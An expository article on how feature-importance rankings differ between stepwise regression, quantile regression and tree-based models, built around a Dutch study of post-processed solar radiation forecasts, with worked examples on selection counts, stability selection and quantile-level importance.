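# Comparing feature-importance rankings across model families: selection counts, quantile regression and split improvement

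## What a feature-importance ranking is, and a study that produced seven

A feature-importance score is meant to express how much an input matters to a predictive model. Sorting the inputs by score gives a feature-importance ranking. Researchers publish these rankings to show which inputs a model relies on, and sometimes to decide which measurements are worth collecting. Importance can be easy to judge in a simple model. In linear regression, which dates from the start of the nineteenth century, an analyst can read an input's effect off its coefficient. Random forests, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, consist of hundreds of decision trees, too many to take in at a glance, but they came with a built-in importance measure, as Christoph Molnar notes in the *Introduction* to *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

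"Importance" can refer to different quantities, though. For decision trees alone, Google's *Variable importances* lists several measures, including the number of times a tree uses an input and the total score of the splits that use it, and warns that they differ in meaning and scale. An input can therefore come second in one ranking and fifth in another without either ranking being wrong.

### Terms and models

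A predictor is an input variable of a model, such as the floor area of a house in a model of house prices. Machine-learning texts usually call it a feature, hence "feature importance". A model consists of a structure and a set of numbers that together turn predictor values into a prediction. Training sets those numbers to make the loss small, where the loss measures how far the predictions are from the true values. Different losses weigh errors differently. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example of five predictions that miss by 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The absolute errors add up to 8 and the squared errors to 16, of which the miss of 3 contributes 9.

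A fit is one model trained on one set of data. Training the same method once on winter data and once on summer data produces two fits, whose feature rankings may well differ. A model can match its training data so closely that it fails on new data, which is called overfitting, so modellers hold back some data to test it on.

Two predictors are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. When the correlation is strong, each predictor contains much of the other's information, so a model can often use either one alone, and this causes most of the difficulties with importance scores.

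A ranking keeps only the order of the scores. The Google glossary gives an example of a tree for house prices in which size scores 5.8, style 4.7 and age 2.5, so the ranking is size, style, age. The ranking would be the same if style had scored 2.6 or 5.7.

Linear regression multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The weight is the change in the prediction when that predictor increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Because the weight depends on the predictor's unit, a large weight does not by itself make a predictor important. When there are many predictors, analysts often select a few with a stepwise procedure, adding or dropping one at a time as long as some criterion improves.

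A quantile is a cut-off point in a distribution. If the 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's noon sunshine is 600 watts per square metre, there is a 90% chance that it will be below 600. The median is the 0.5 quantile. When a forecast is made up of many quantiles, their spread shows how uncertain it is, and the closer together they are, the less uncertain the forecast. Quantile regression fits a linear formula to a chosen quantile, whereas ordinary regression fits one to the average.

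A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test, or split, typically compares one predictor with a threshold (is cloud cover above 60%?), and the answer determines which test comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. In a tree that predicts a number, the prediction is usually the average outcome of the training cases that reached that leaf. The training algorithm builds the tree from the top, choosing at each split the predictor and threshold that best separate high outcomes from low ones.

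An ensemble combines many trees because a single tree often predicts poorly. Google describes two common methods. A random forest grows each tree independently on a random sample of the cases, usually considering only a random subset of the predictors at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another. Each new tree depends on all the earlier ones because it targets the error they have left, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of its correction.

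### The Dutch solar radiation study

The following sections use *Comparison of statistical post-processing methods for probabilistic NWP forecasts of solar radiation* (Bakker, Whan and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute. Its goal was to improve the solar radiation forecasts that operators of solar panels and power grids depend on. NWP stands for numerical weather prediction, the computer simulation of the atmosphere. The institute's weather model, HARMONIE-AROME, already forecasts solar radiation, but some of its errors are systematic. Post-processing means comparing past forecasts with what instruments then recorded and fitting a correction. Most of the predictors in the study are therefore forecasts themselves.

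The target was hourly average global radiation, which is all the short-wave radiation that reaches a horizontal surface. The observations came from 30 weather stations between April 2016 and March 2018. Bakker and colleagues divided each observation by the radiation expected under a cloudless sky, which removes the large daily and seasonal cycles and leaves mainly the effect of the weather.

They gave every method the same 34 potential predictors. The weather model supplied 24: temperature, humidity, rain, several kinds of radiation, and three measures of cloud and moisture. Many of these are given separately for different layers of air (below 2,000 metres, from 2,000 to 6,000, and above), and the cloud and moisture variables also as a total for the whole column. A separate model of atmospheric composition, CAMS, supplied two measures of aerosols, the fine particles that dim sunlight, and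 one of ozone. The other seven describe time and place, such as the day of the year and the distance to the coast. The predictors overlap a lot. For quantile regression, the team had to add a little random noise to them because the calculation breaks down when one predictor is an exact combination of others.

Bakker and colleagues pooled the stations but fitted each method separately for each season and lead time, the number of hours between the start of the forecast and the hour being forecast. Thirty lead times had enough daylight. Each third of the record served once as the test set, which makes up to 360 fits per method, each with around 3,200 training cases and 1,600 test cases. Every fit produced 49 quantiles, from 0.02 to 0.98.

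In four of the seven methods, a stepwise procedure picked the predictors and stopped after at most five steps. Two of these are parametric regressions, which assume a shape for the distribution of radiation (a gamma distribution in one, a normal distribution cut off at zero in the other) and fit its parameters with linear formulas. They had one further step for the spread of the distribution. The other two are quantile regression and a quantile regression neural network, which replaces the linear formula with a small network of one hidden layer.

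The remaining three methods are tree-based. Quantile regression forests are random forests that estimate quantiles from the training values in the leaves. Generalized random forests work similarly but choose each split to make the distributions on its two sides as different as possible. Both used 500 trees, each grown on half of the cases, with a third of the predictors available at each split. Gradient boosting used 100 trees of depth 1, meaning one split each, and a learning rate of 0.1 to scale down each tree's correction.

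For the stepwise-based methods, Bakker and colleagues ranked the predictors by selection count, the number of times the procedure chose each one. For the tree-based methods, they ranked them by the improvement from the splits on each predictor, averaged over all trees in all fits. They add that the three software packages define improvement "slightly differently", but the difference may be larger than that. For generalized random forests, grf-labs' *variable importance* describes a count of splits weighted by their depth in the tree, which does not measure improvement.

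The table gives each predictor's rank under each method. A dash means the predictor was not in that method's top ten. The first four rank columns are for the stepwise-based methods, and the last three are for the tree-based methods.

| Predictor | Gamma | Truncated normal | Quantile regression | Quantile neural network | Quantile forest | Generalized forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
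| Global radiation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative humidity, low | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Direct radiation, surface | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative humidity, middle | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | – | – | 10 |
| Cloud cover, total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cloud cover, low | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Aerosol optical depth | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Day of the year | 8 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
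| Precipitable water, total | 9 | – | 9 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Ångström exponent (aerosols) | 10 | – | – | – | – | – | 8 |
| Cloud water, low | – | 8 | – | – | 7 | 7 | – |
| Cloud cover, high | – | 9 | 4 | 9 | – | – | – |
| Temperature, low | – | 10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cloud cover, middle | – | – | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Precipitable water, middle | – | – | – | 8 | – | – | – |
| Height of the sun (cosine of zenith angle) | – | – | – | 10 | – | – | – |
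| Cloud water, total | – | – | – | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rain | – | – | – | – | 9 | 8 | – |
| Cloud water, middle | – | – | – | – | 10 | 9 | – |
| Precipitable water, low | – | – | – | – | – | – | 9 |

Global radiation ranks first in every ranking except the one from quantile regression, where it ranks second. Its high rank is expected because it is the weather model's forecast of the quantity the methods predict. Low-level humidity, total cloud cover and low cloud cover also appear in all seven rankings. The rankings from the tree-based methods agree closely, with the same top four predictors in the same order.

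In every stepwise list, relative humidity in the lowest layer ranks above direct radiation, the part of sunlight that arrives straight from the sun. The order is reversed in every tree list. Direct radiation does not appear in the neural network's top ten.

Total cloud water, the amount of water held in clouds over the whole column of air, ranks third in all three tree lists but appears in none of the stepwise top tens. A reader would count it among the main influences on the forecast after seeing only the tree lists, but would not learn from the stepwise lists that it was a candidate.

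Aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much particles in the air dim sunlight, shows the opposite pattern. It ranks between fifth and eighth in the four stepwise lists and is missing from all three tree lists. One tree list, from gradient boosting, does include a different aerosol measure, the Ångström exponent, in eighth place.

Bakker and colleagues caution that, because the two groups in the table use different definitions of importance, "we cannot directly compare the resulting rankings". They then attribute the swap between humidity and direct radiation to the correlation between global and direct radiation and to the way trees branch. That may well be right, but it treats the swap as a difference between the models when, by their own caution, it could come partly from the scores. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) plot a random forest's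 importance scores beside those of a logistic regression for the same heart-disease data, and find some of the same variables near the top of both. They still advise clinical researchers against using measures specific to one type of model to compare explanations across models.

Neither group forecast much better than the other, so forecast skill gives little reason to prefer either group's ranking. On the continuous ranked probability skill score, which compares a whole probabilistic forecast with one based only on the average climate (0 means no better, 1 means perfect), all seven methods reached about 0.4 for the first day and 0.3 to 0.35 for the second. Quantile regression (a stepwise method) and generalized random forests (a tree method) did slightly better than the rest. The methods differed most clearly under nearly clear skies, where the tree-based methods and quantile regression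 did better. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Improving solar radiation forecasts using advanced statistical post-processing methods*, Bakker (2019) had found the neural network worst overall. Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2025) also found a small difference between groups in more recent work on solar power, *Improving model chain approaches for probabilistic solar energy forecasting through post-processing*, with machine-learning methods only slightly ahead of statistical ones.

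Models that predict about equally well can use their predictors differently, so their importance rankings can differ even when researchers apply the same measure to all of them. Two studies did this with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the predictors and works for any type of model. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the most important predictors differed substantially between models whose accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), on a process for making fine fibres, reports an average rank correlation of 0.584 between models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The same predictor ranked first in every model, and rankings were more similar among tree-based models than between model families. The Dutch comparison changes both the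 model and the importance measure, so readers cannot tell from its table alone how much of the disagreement comes from each.

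## Counting how often stepwise selection picks a predictor

Four of the seven rankings in the Dutch study are based on selection counts, and the meaning of a count depends on how the selection procedure chooses predictors.

### How stepwise selection works

Forward selection starts from a model with only a constant, adds the candidate predictor that improves the model most, and repeats this with the remaining candidates. Backward elimination starts with every candidate in the model and repeatedly drops the least useful one. Stepwise selection combines the two, so a predictor added early can be removed later. Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues (2020), in *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, report that biostatisticians widely prefer backward elimination because it starts from a plausible model. Bakker and colleagues started from a constant and allowed both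 additions and removals.

The algorithm needs a criterion for "improves". Bakker and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (for quantile regression, its average over the quantiles):

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of coefficients and other parameters that the model estimates, and $L$ is the likelihood, or how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better. An extra predictor usually adds one parameter, which raises the AIC by 2, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including. Sauerbrei and colleagues translate this into a significance test with a threshold of p = 0.157, which is far more lenient than the usual 0.05.

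Suppose a fit has four candidate predictors. Each cell in the table gives the AIC that would result from adding that predictor at that step. The numbers are invented.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 2,404 | 2,006 | 1,968 | 1,964 |
| Global radiation | **2,006** | in | in | in |
| Direct radiation | 2,046 | 2,000 | **1,964** | in |
| Relative humidity | 2,306 | **1,968** | in | in |
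| Ozone | 2,405 | 2,007 | 1,969 | 1,965 |

The procedure selects global radiation first, narrowly ahead of direct radiation. Once global radiation is in the model, direct radiation adds little, so the procedure selects humidity second, although humidity was a much weaker predictor on its own. It adds direct radiation third. Adding ozone never lowers the AIC, so the procedure stops there (assuming that no removal would lower it either). Bakker and colleagues explain the high rank of humidity in their stepwise lists in much the same way.

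Stepwise selection can miss the best set of predictors because it doesn't try every combination. Picking five predictors out of 34 by adding one at a time takes 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 = 160 trial models, whereas trying every possible set of five would take 278,256.

A run normally ends when no change lowers the AIC. In the solar study, though, the five-step cap probably ended most runs, because each fit had around 3,200 training cases and weaker predictors can pass the AIC test when there is more data. Bakker and colleagues chose the cap because it worked best for their forecasts.

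### From choices to counts

To get from these choices to a ranking, an analyst gives each predictor one point for every fit that keeps it. If $S_f$ is the set of predictors kept in fit $f$, the count for predictor $j$ over $F$ fits is

$$C_j = \sum_{f=1}^{F} \mathbf{1}\{j \in S_f\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if $j$ is in the set and 0 otherwise.

Bakker and colleagues published the order of the predictors but not the counts, so the limits given here are calculated from their study design. With 30 lead times, 4 seasons and 3 cross-validation folds, there were at most 360 fits, and probably slightly fewer because some of those lead times fall in darkness in winter. At five steps per fit, 360 fits allow at most 1,800 selections, an average of about 53 for each of the 34 predictors. The two parametric regressions had an extra step, which raises their maximum to 2,160.

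With five selections per fit, the tenth-ranked predictor cannot have entered more than half of the fits, because ten predictors that each did so would need more than five selections per fit. Little else about the counts can be inferred from the ranks. The second-ranked predictor could have entered 359 fits or 200, and adjacent predictors could differ by one fit or a hundred.

A count measures how often stepwise selection picks a predictor, given what is already in the model. A pick counts the same whether it comes first or fifth, whether the predictor raises or lowers the forecast, and however large the effect is.

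Counts also have a ceiling. If global radiation and humidity were both in all 360 fits, they would tie, even if one improved the forecasts ten times as much as the other. Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, came close to such a tie when they modelled cardiovascular risk in 4,769 Austrian men and repeated backward elimination on 1,000 random halves of the data. The procedure kept age in 100% of the runs, blood-pressure medication in 98.5% and smoking in 98.2%. Yet in the model with all predictors, the coefficient for age was about 10 times its standard error, against 4.5 times for medication and 4.2 times for smoking. The evidence for age was far stronger, but its selection frequency was only slightly higher.

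Averaging a weak predictor's coefficients over only the fits that kept it tends to overstate its effect, because the predictor is usually selected when its effect happens to look large. Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018) proposed a measure of this bias in *Variable selection*, and Wallisch and colleagues applied it to the Austrian data. In the runs that kept diabetes, its coefficient was on average about 45% larger than in the full model. For glucose in urine, which was kept in only 6.7% of the runs, the coefficient was more than four times as large.

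### What moves the counts besides the predictors

The counts depend heavily on the step limit. With a limit of one step, global radiation would probably account for nearly all selections. With no limit, many predictors would be selected almost every time, so their counts would all be close to the maximum.

The penalty also affects how many predictors are selected. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's 2 points per parameter with the logarithm of the sample size, so it gets stricter as the sample grows. Sauerbrei and colleagues give its equivalent significance thresholds as 0.032 for 100 cases and 0.014 for 400. By the same formula, the threshold for 3,200 cases would be about 0.0045. In *Comparison of subset selection methods in linear regression*, which used Russian data on substance abuse and quality of life, backward elimination kept 29 predictors under AIC and 13 under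 BIC. Forward selection kept 27 and 11, so the direction made much less difference than the penalty.

Stepwise selection sometimes picks predictors that have no effect. Wallisch and colleagues simulated data with 17 candidate predictors, only eight of which had any effect. As the sample grew, the selection frequency of the other nine approached about 0.157, as the AIC threshold implies. Without a step limit, a predictor with no effect could therefore be expected to be selected in about 57 of 360 fits. The five-step cap would lower that figure by an unknown amount, so a small count in the solar study is weak evidence that a predictor had any influence.

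The 360 fits are also not independent. In three-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share half their cases. Midnight forecasts for 12 and 36 hours ahead are both for noon, so their fits use largely the same observations. Bakker and colleagues also averaged the weather-model predictors over three lead times, which makes the predictors for neighbouring lead times even more alike.

A rough calculation shows how much the overlap could increase chance variation in the counts. If all 360 fits were independent, a predictor with an even chance of selection in each would typically be selected within about 9 or 10 times of 180. At the other extreme, if all 30 lead times in a given season and fold always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent results, each counted 30 times, and the typical deviation would be about 52. The actual deviation is somewhere in between, so a gap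 of 20 or 30 selections between two predictors could easily be chance.

### Repeating the selection on resampled data

Statisticians have long used a relative of the selection count to find out how far a selected model depends on the accidents of its data. They draw many random samples from one dataset, run the same selection on each, and record the share of runs in which each predictor survives. With $B$ samples,

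$$\hat{\pi}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{j \in S_b\}$$

A predictor's inclusion frequency is how often stepwise selection picks it. The early work that Wallisch and colleagues cite on this measure includes Gong (1982), Chen and George (1985), and Sauerbrei and Schumacher (1992), who set out a bootstrap procedure for building survival models. The bootstrap draws cases from the original sample with replacement to make a new sample of the same size, so some cases appear several times and others not at all.

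Dividing the solar count by the number of fits gives a selection frequency, as in resampling, but the fits are of a different kind. Resampling repeats one prediction problem, so its frequency estimates the chance that the procedure would pick the predictor again on similar data. The solar count covers different problems. A predictor that was indispensable in winter and useless otherwise could be selected in at most 90 of the 360 fits, the same count expected for one with a 25% chance in every season. The solar count therefore measures how broadly a predictor is selected across problems, which may interest a forecaster, rather than how stable its selection is within one problem.

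Inclusion frequencies also show how unstable a single selected model can be. In the Austrian data, backward elimination on the full dataset kept diabetes and dropped triglycerides, a measure of blood fat, although their frequencies were similar (39% and 32%). That model's exact set of predictors came up in only 6% of the runs, and no other set came up more often.

The resampling method affects the estimated frequencies. In the simulation by Wallisch and colleagues, with 750 cases, selection on fresh datasets found exactly the right set of predictors 18.8% of the time. The average estimate of that rate was 12.4% from half-size samples drawn without replacement and 2.4% from the bootstrap. For the inclusion frequencies of individual predictors, the bootstrap had smaller errors when the predictor had a real effect, and half-size samples had smaller errors when it had none. Wallisch and colleagues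 recommend half-size samples for estimating inclusion frequencies.

Another improvement is to measure how often the procedure selects pure noise. *Revisiting Pearl's influenza studies by bootstrapping for forward variable selection* adds a column of random numbers to the candidates and runs forward selection on 2,500 bootstrap samples, with fresh random numbers each time. How often the random column is selected then helps set the threshold for the real predictors. A similar column in the solar study would have shown which predictors, if any, scored no better than chance.

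### Stability selection

Stability selection adds a threshold and, under certain conditions, a limit on the number of false choices. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection procedure on about 100 random halves of the data and keep every predictor whose selection frequency reaches a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.9. The procedure can be forward selection with a fixed number of steps, but their main example is the lasso, a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero.

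"Stability Selection" tested its method on data about vitamin B2 production in bacteria, with 4,088 genes as candidate predictors. The values of all but six genes were scrambled, so only those six could have a real connection with the outcome. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 scrambled genes. The first four genes chosen by stability selection were all unscrambled.

The guarantee concerns $V$, the number of noise predictors that end up in the final set:

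$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi_{\text{thr}} - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{thr}}$ is the threshold, $q$ the average number of predictors chosen per half-sample, and $p$ the number of candidates. With the solar study's 34 candidates and five choices, a threshold of 0.9 would limit the expected number of false choices to 0.92, in a final set of at most five. A threshold of 0.6 would allow 3.7 in a set of at most eight, which is a very weak guarantee. With 4,088 candidates, five choices and a threshold of 0.9, the limit would be below 0.01, so the method is much better suited to genetics than to a list of 34 weather variables.

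The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and that the procedure is equally likely to select each noise predictor. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the second condition is stronger than one would wish, though they found that the bound held up well on real data. Both conditions look doubtful for solar radiation, because neighbouring stations have similar weather on the same day, and a noise predictor correlated with cloud cover is more likely to be selected than one that isn't.

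Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the second condition. They randomly split the data into two non-overlapping halves, run the selection on each, and repeat this 50 times by default. A predictor's selection frequency is again the share of all half-samples in which the procedure picks it.

Pairing the halves gives a short proof that a predictor with probability $p_j$ of being selected in any one half reaches a threshold $\tau$ above one half with probability at most $p_j^2/(2\tau - 1)$. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.6, so a predictor must be selected in at least 60 of the 100 halves. One selection from each of the 50 pairs would give only 50, so both halves must select it in at least 10 pairs, or 20% of them. If its chance of selection in any one half is 5%, the chance that both halves of a pair select it is 0.25%, because the halves are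 independent. The share of pairs in which both halves select it therefore averages 0.25%, so it can reach 20% with probability at most 0.25/20, or 1.25%.

The trade-off is a weaker claim, because Shah and Samworth limit the number of predictors that get through despite a low selection probability, not the number with no real effect. A useless predictor can still pass if the procedure picks it often. The frequencies also describe selection with half the data, and a predictor may do better with all of it.

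Researchers sometimes use the threshold without the rest of the method. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models for breast cancer risk* calls a predictor stable if it is selected in more than 70% of 1,000 bootstrap samples. This convention is reasonable, but most of Shah and Samworth's proofs do not cover the bootstrap, so their guarantee does not apply to this cut-off. Outliers are also a problem. Werner (2022), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, shows that a few corrupted values can completely mislead the selection, and finds that keeping a fixed number of top-ranked predictors generally resists this better than using a threshold.

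Some researchers do treat these frequencies as importance scores. For example, Faletto and Bien (2022) rank predictors by them in *Cluster Stability Selection*, but warn that closely correlated predictors can divide the selections among themselves, which lowers each one's frequency. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) aims to exclude irrelevant predictors that are correlated with relevant ones. It adds random noise to the predictors before each fit and extends Shah and Samworth's bound to the averaged frequencies. The resulting scores still do not measure effect size.

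### How stable is the whole set?

Frequencies describe predictors one at a time. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, instead score the agreement between all the selected sets, using a measure that Nogueira and colleagues introduced in 2018:

$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j} s_j^2}{\frac{q}{p}\left(1 - \frac{q}{p}\right)}$$

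The numerator is the average of $s_j^2$, the variance of an indicator that is 1 when predictor $j$ is selected and 0 when it isn't. The denominator is the variance expected if the procedure picked $q$ predictors at random each time. The score is 1 if the selected sets are identical and about 0 if they are random. By the usual convention, a score above 0.75 is excellent and one below 0.4 is poor.

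With five predictors chosen from 34 candidates, the score would be about 0.77 if four predictors were in every fit and the fifth place rotated evenly among the other 30. It would drop to about 0.56 if only three were fixed and two places rotated. Calculating the score requires the selection counts and the number of fits; a ranking alone is not enough. The solar study would also need separate scores by season and lead time, since changing predictors between winter and summer may be a sensible response to different weather.

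Nouraie and Muller also plot the score as samples accumulate, to see when more runs stop changing it. In their simulated data, with 50 cases and 500 candidate predictors, only two of which mattered, the lasso penalty with the lowest cross-validation error gave poor stability. A setting that predicts well can therefore produce an unreliable list of predictors. This is a reason to be cautious about the counts from Bakker and colleagues, who tuned their step limit for forecasting.

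## Importance in quantile regression

The quantile regression ranking is the hardest to interpret of the four stepwise rankings in the Dutch study, because quantile regression fits a separate formula for each quantile, and a predictor can matter for some quantiles but not others.

### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression minimises squared error, which makes it predict the average. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss, which penalises forecasts that are too low differently from forecasts that are too high. If $u$ is the observation minus the forecast and $\tau$ is the quantile level (0.9 for the 0.9 quantile), the loss is

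$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the forecast for the 0.9 quantile is 600 watts per square metre. An observation of 700 gives a loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and an observation of 500 gives 0.1 × 100 = 10. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per watt for every observation above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per watt for every observation below it. The two effects balance when one observation in ten is above the forecast, which makes it the 0.9 quantile. At $\tau = 0.5$, errors of the same size in either direction give the same loss, and the result is the median.

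In linear quantile regression every coefficient depends on the quantile level:

$$q_\tau(x) = \beta_0(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)x_1 + \dots + \beta_p(\tau)x_p$$

The solar study forecast 49 quantiles, so each predictor that a fit kept had 49 coefficients, and 49 importances.

### A predictor that affects only the spread

A small invented example shows how far these importances can differ. Let

$$Y = X_1 + (1 + X_2)\,e$$

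where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $e$ is random noise with a standard normal distribution. $X_1$ shifts the outcome up, while $X_2$ makes it more variable. If $z_\tau$ is the $\tau$ quantile of the noise, the quantiles of $Y$ are

$$q_\tau = z_\tau + X_1 + z_\tau X_2$$

The coefficient of $X_1$ is therefore 1 at every quantile, and the coefficient of $X_2$ is $z_\tau$. The table also shows how much the average pinball loss rises when the best forecast is made without one of the predictors.

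| | 0.1 quantile | Median | 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient of $X_2$ | −1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Rise in loss without $X_1$ | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Rise in loss without $X_2$ | 3.0% | 0% | 3.0% |

$X_2$ has no effect on the mean or the median of $Y$, so a ranking based on either will not detect its importance, no matter how much data there is. Yet it is the more important predictor at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Its coefficient is larger than that of $X_1$ below about the 0.16 quantile and above about the 0.84 quantile. These ranges include 14 of the 49 quantiles in the solar study.

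Variables that predict spread matter in solar forecasting too. Bakker and colleagues think quantile regression did well under nearly clear skies because it fits each quantile separately, so it can narrow the forecast distribution when the weather is easy to predict.

### Getting one ranking from many quantiles

The simplest approach is to standardise the coefficients, multiplying each by its predictor's standard deviation to remove the effect of units, and rank them at each quantile. To get a single ranking, an analyst has to choose one quantile or average over several. In the example, the coefficients of $X_2$ average to zero over the 49 quantiles because the positive and negative values cancel. Averaging their absolute values gives 0.76, against 1 for $X_1$. This ranks $X_1$ first overall and hides that $X_2$ ranks first in the tails.

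Coefficients also don't show how much a predictor improves the forecast. Noh, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom (2011), in *On Assessing Model Adequacy in Linear Quantile Regression*, simulated an outcome with three predictors whose coefficients were 1, −2 and 3. They scored each predictor by the fraction of the pinball loss that it removed when added to the other two. At the median the scores were 0.188, 0.437 and 0.593. When the noise was twice as large, the first predictor's score fell to 0.057, although its coefficient was still 1.

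Their score is a version of R1, a measure that Koenker and Machado (1999), in *Paper on R1*, proposed as a counterpart to the familiar R² of ordinary regression:

$$R^1(\tau) = 1 - \frac{\text{pinball loss of the model}}{\text{pinball loss of a model with only a constant}}$$

An R1 of 0 means the predictors don't help at that quantile, and 1 means a perfect fit. In the invented example, R1 is about 0.019 at the median and 0.045 at the 0.9 quantile.

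An analyst can rank predictors by computing R1 for each one alone or, as in the simulation, by measuring what each adds to the others. Noh and colleagues did both with body measurements of 251 men. Waist size alone had an R1 of 0.44 for median body fat, compared with 0.34 for body mass index. At the 0.9 quantile the figures were 0.44 and 0.35, but the confidence intervals overlapped more, so the evidence for ranking waist size first was weaker. Adding wrist size to waist size removed only about 6% of the remaining loss at any quantile.

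R1 values are not on the same scale as R². If the data are normally distributed with constant spread, a predictor that explains 36% of the variance leaves 64%, so typical errors shrink to √0.64 = 80% of their former size and R1 is 0.2. The documentation for *goodfit*, a function in the R programming language, warns against comparing the two measures. R1 can be larger than R², although the documentation states that it is always smaller. In an example from Noh and colleagues, the predictor affects only the spread, so R² is zero but R1 is positive at every quantile except the median.

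In *question*, a thread on an R mailing list, Roger Koenker (2013) explained that his quantile regression software does not compute R1 automatically because "R-squared is evil". He gave the formula anyway, noting that the result is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only if the smaller model is nested in the larger one and both are for the same quantile.

R1 still gives one score per quantile, and how these scores are combined can determine the ranking. In the invented example, the average pinball loss over all quantiles rises by 1.9% without $X_1$ and by 0.9% without $X_2$. $X_1$ therefore ranks first with about twice the score of $X_2$, although a user who cares about extreme outcomes would want $X_2$ first.

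A Shapley decomposition divides R1 among the predictors by averaning what each adds over all the orders in which they could enter the model. In *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) say that for the shares to be meaningful, a measure of fit should never fall when a predictor is added, should be zero for a model with no predictors, and should have an upper limit of 1. They don't cover quantile regression, but R1 meets all three conditions on the data used for fitting. In the invented example, $X_1$ gets all of the R1 at the median but only 38% at the 0.9 quantile, where $X_2$ gets 62%. Such percentages can make a predictor look more useful than it is, since 62% of an R1 of 0.045 is less than 0.03.

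In *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021) worked out Shapley shares of the pinball loss for several known formulas. They used Shapley values partly because the scores for single predictors can sum to more than 1. This happens at quantiles above about 0.96 when the outcome is the product of two independent exponential variables.

For a linear formula with normally distributed predictors, they found the same shares at every quantile. With two independent predictors, one with twice the standard deviation of the other, their formula gives 28% and 72%. Decomposing the variance would give 20% and 80%, so the shares depend on the loss even when the model is the same.

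Another of their examples shows that importance can depend on the quantile even when the coefficients don't. Let $Y = X_1 - X_2$, where the predictors are independent and exponentially distributed, so they are usually small but occasionally very large. The coefficients are 1 and −1 at every quantile. But a very high outcome requires a high $X_1$, and a very low one requires a high $X_2$, so $X_1$ matters more above the median and $X_2$ matters more below it.

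The main practical obstacle is computation. An exact Shapley decomposition requires fitting a model for every subset of the predictors, which means about 17 billion models per quantile for the solar study's 34 candidates.

Bakker and colleagues used the same predictors for all quantiles, which avoided producing 49 rankings. Their stepwise procedure used the average AIC, so a predictor entered the formulas for all the quantiles or for none.

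Averaging can exclude a predictor that helps at only a few quantiles. Suppose adding a predictor lowers the AIC by 8 at each of the five highest quantiles, which is strong evidence that it helps there, and raises it by 1 at each of the other 44. The total change is −40 + 44 = +4, so the procedure rejects the predictor. If the predictor instead lowered the AIC by 20 at each of those five quantiles, the total would be −56 and it would enter all 49 formulas. It would then add one to the count, the same as a predictor that helped at every quantile.

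The published ranking therefore cannot show which predictors affect the level of radiation and which affect its uncertainty. High cloud cover, for example, ranks fourth under quantile regression but no higher than ninth in any other list. It may be especially useful for the outer quantiles, but this is little more than a guess, because it ranks only ninth in the quantile neural network, which also forecasts those quantiles. The 49 coefficients from each fit would help to test this.

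### What quantile forests measure

A quantile forest can forecast every quantile and still have an importance score that reflects only how features help predict the mean. The standard version, from Meinshausen's *Quantile Regression Forests* (2006), grows its trees exactly as an ordinary random forest does, choosing splits that reduce the squared error around the mean rather than the pinball loss. Unlike an ordinary forest, it keeps all the outcomes in each leaf, not just their average. To forecast, it finds the leaf that the new case reaches in each tree, gives more weight to training cases that often share a leaf with it, and reads the quantiles off the weighted outcomes.

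The importance score is also the one used for standard random forests. In *Quantile Regression Forests*, the manual for the software that the solar study used, Meinshausen tells users to convert the forest back into a standard random forest and describes the resulting score as the "importance measure from the standard RF". The quantile forest column in the Dutch table therefore ranks predictors by how much they help to predict average radiation, although the forecasts were quantiles.

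In the invented example, $X_2$ would have almost no importance in such a forest. Splitting the cases at $X_2 = 0.5$ produces two groups with the same mean, so apart from chance the split does not reduce the squared error. The forest may still detect some of the change in spread, because it chooses each split from a random subset of the predictors and will sometimes have to use $X_2$, but the importance score does not reflect this.

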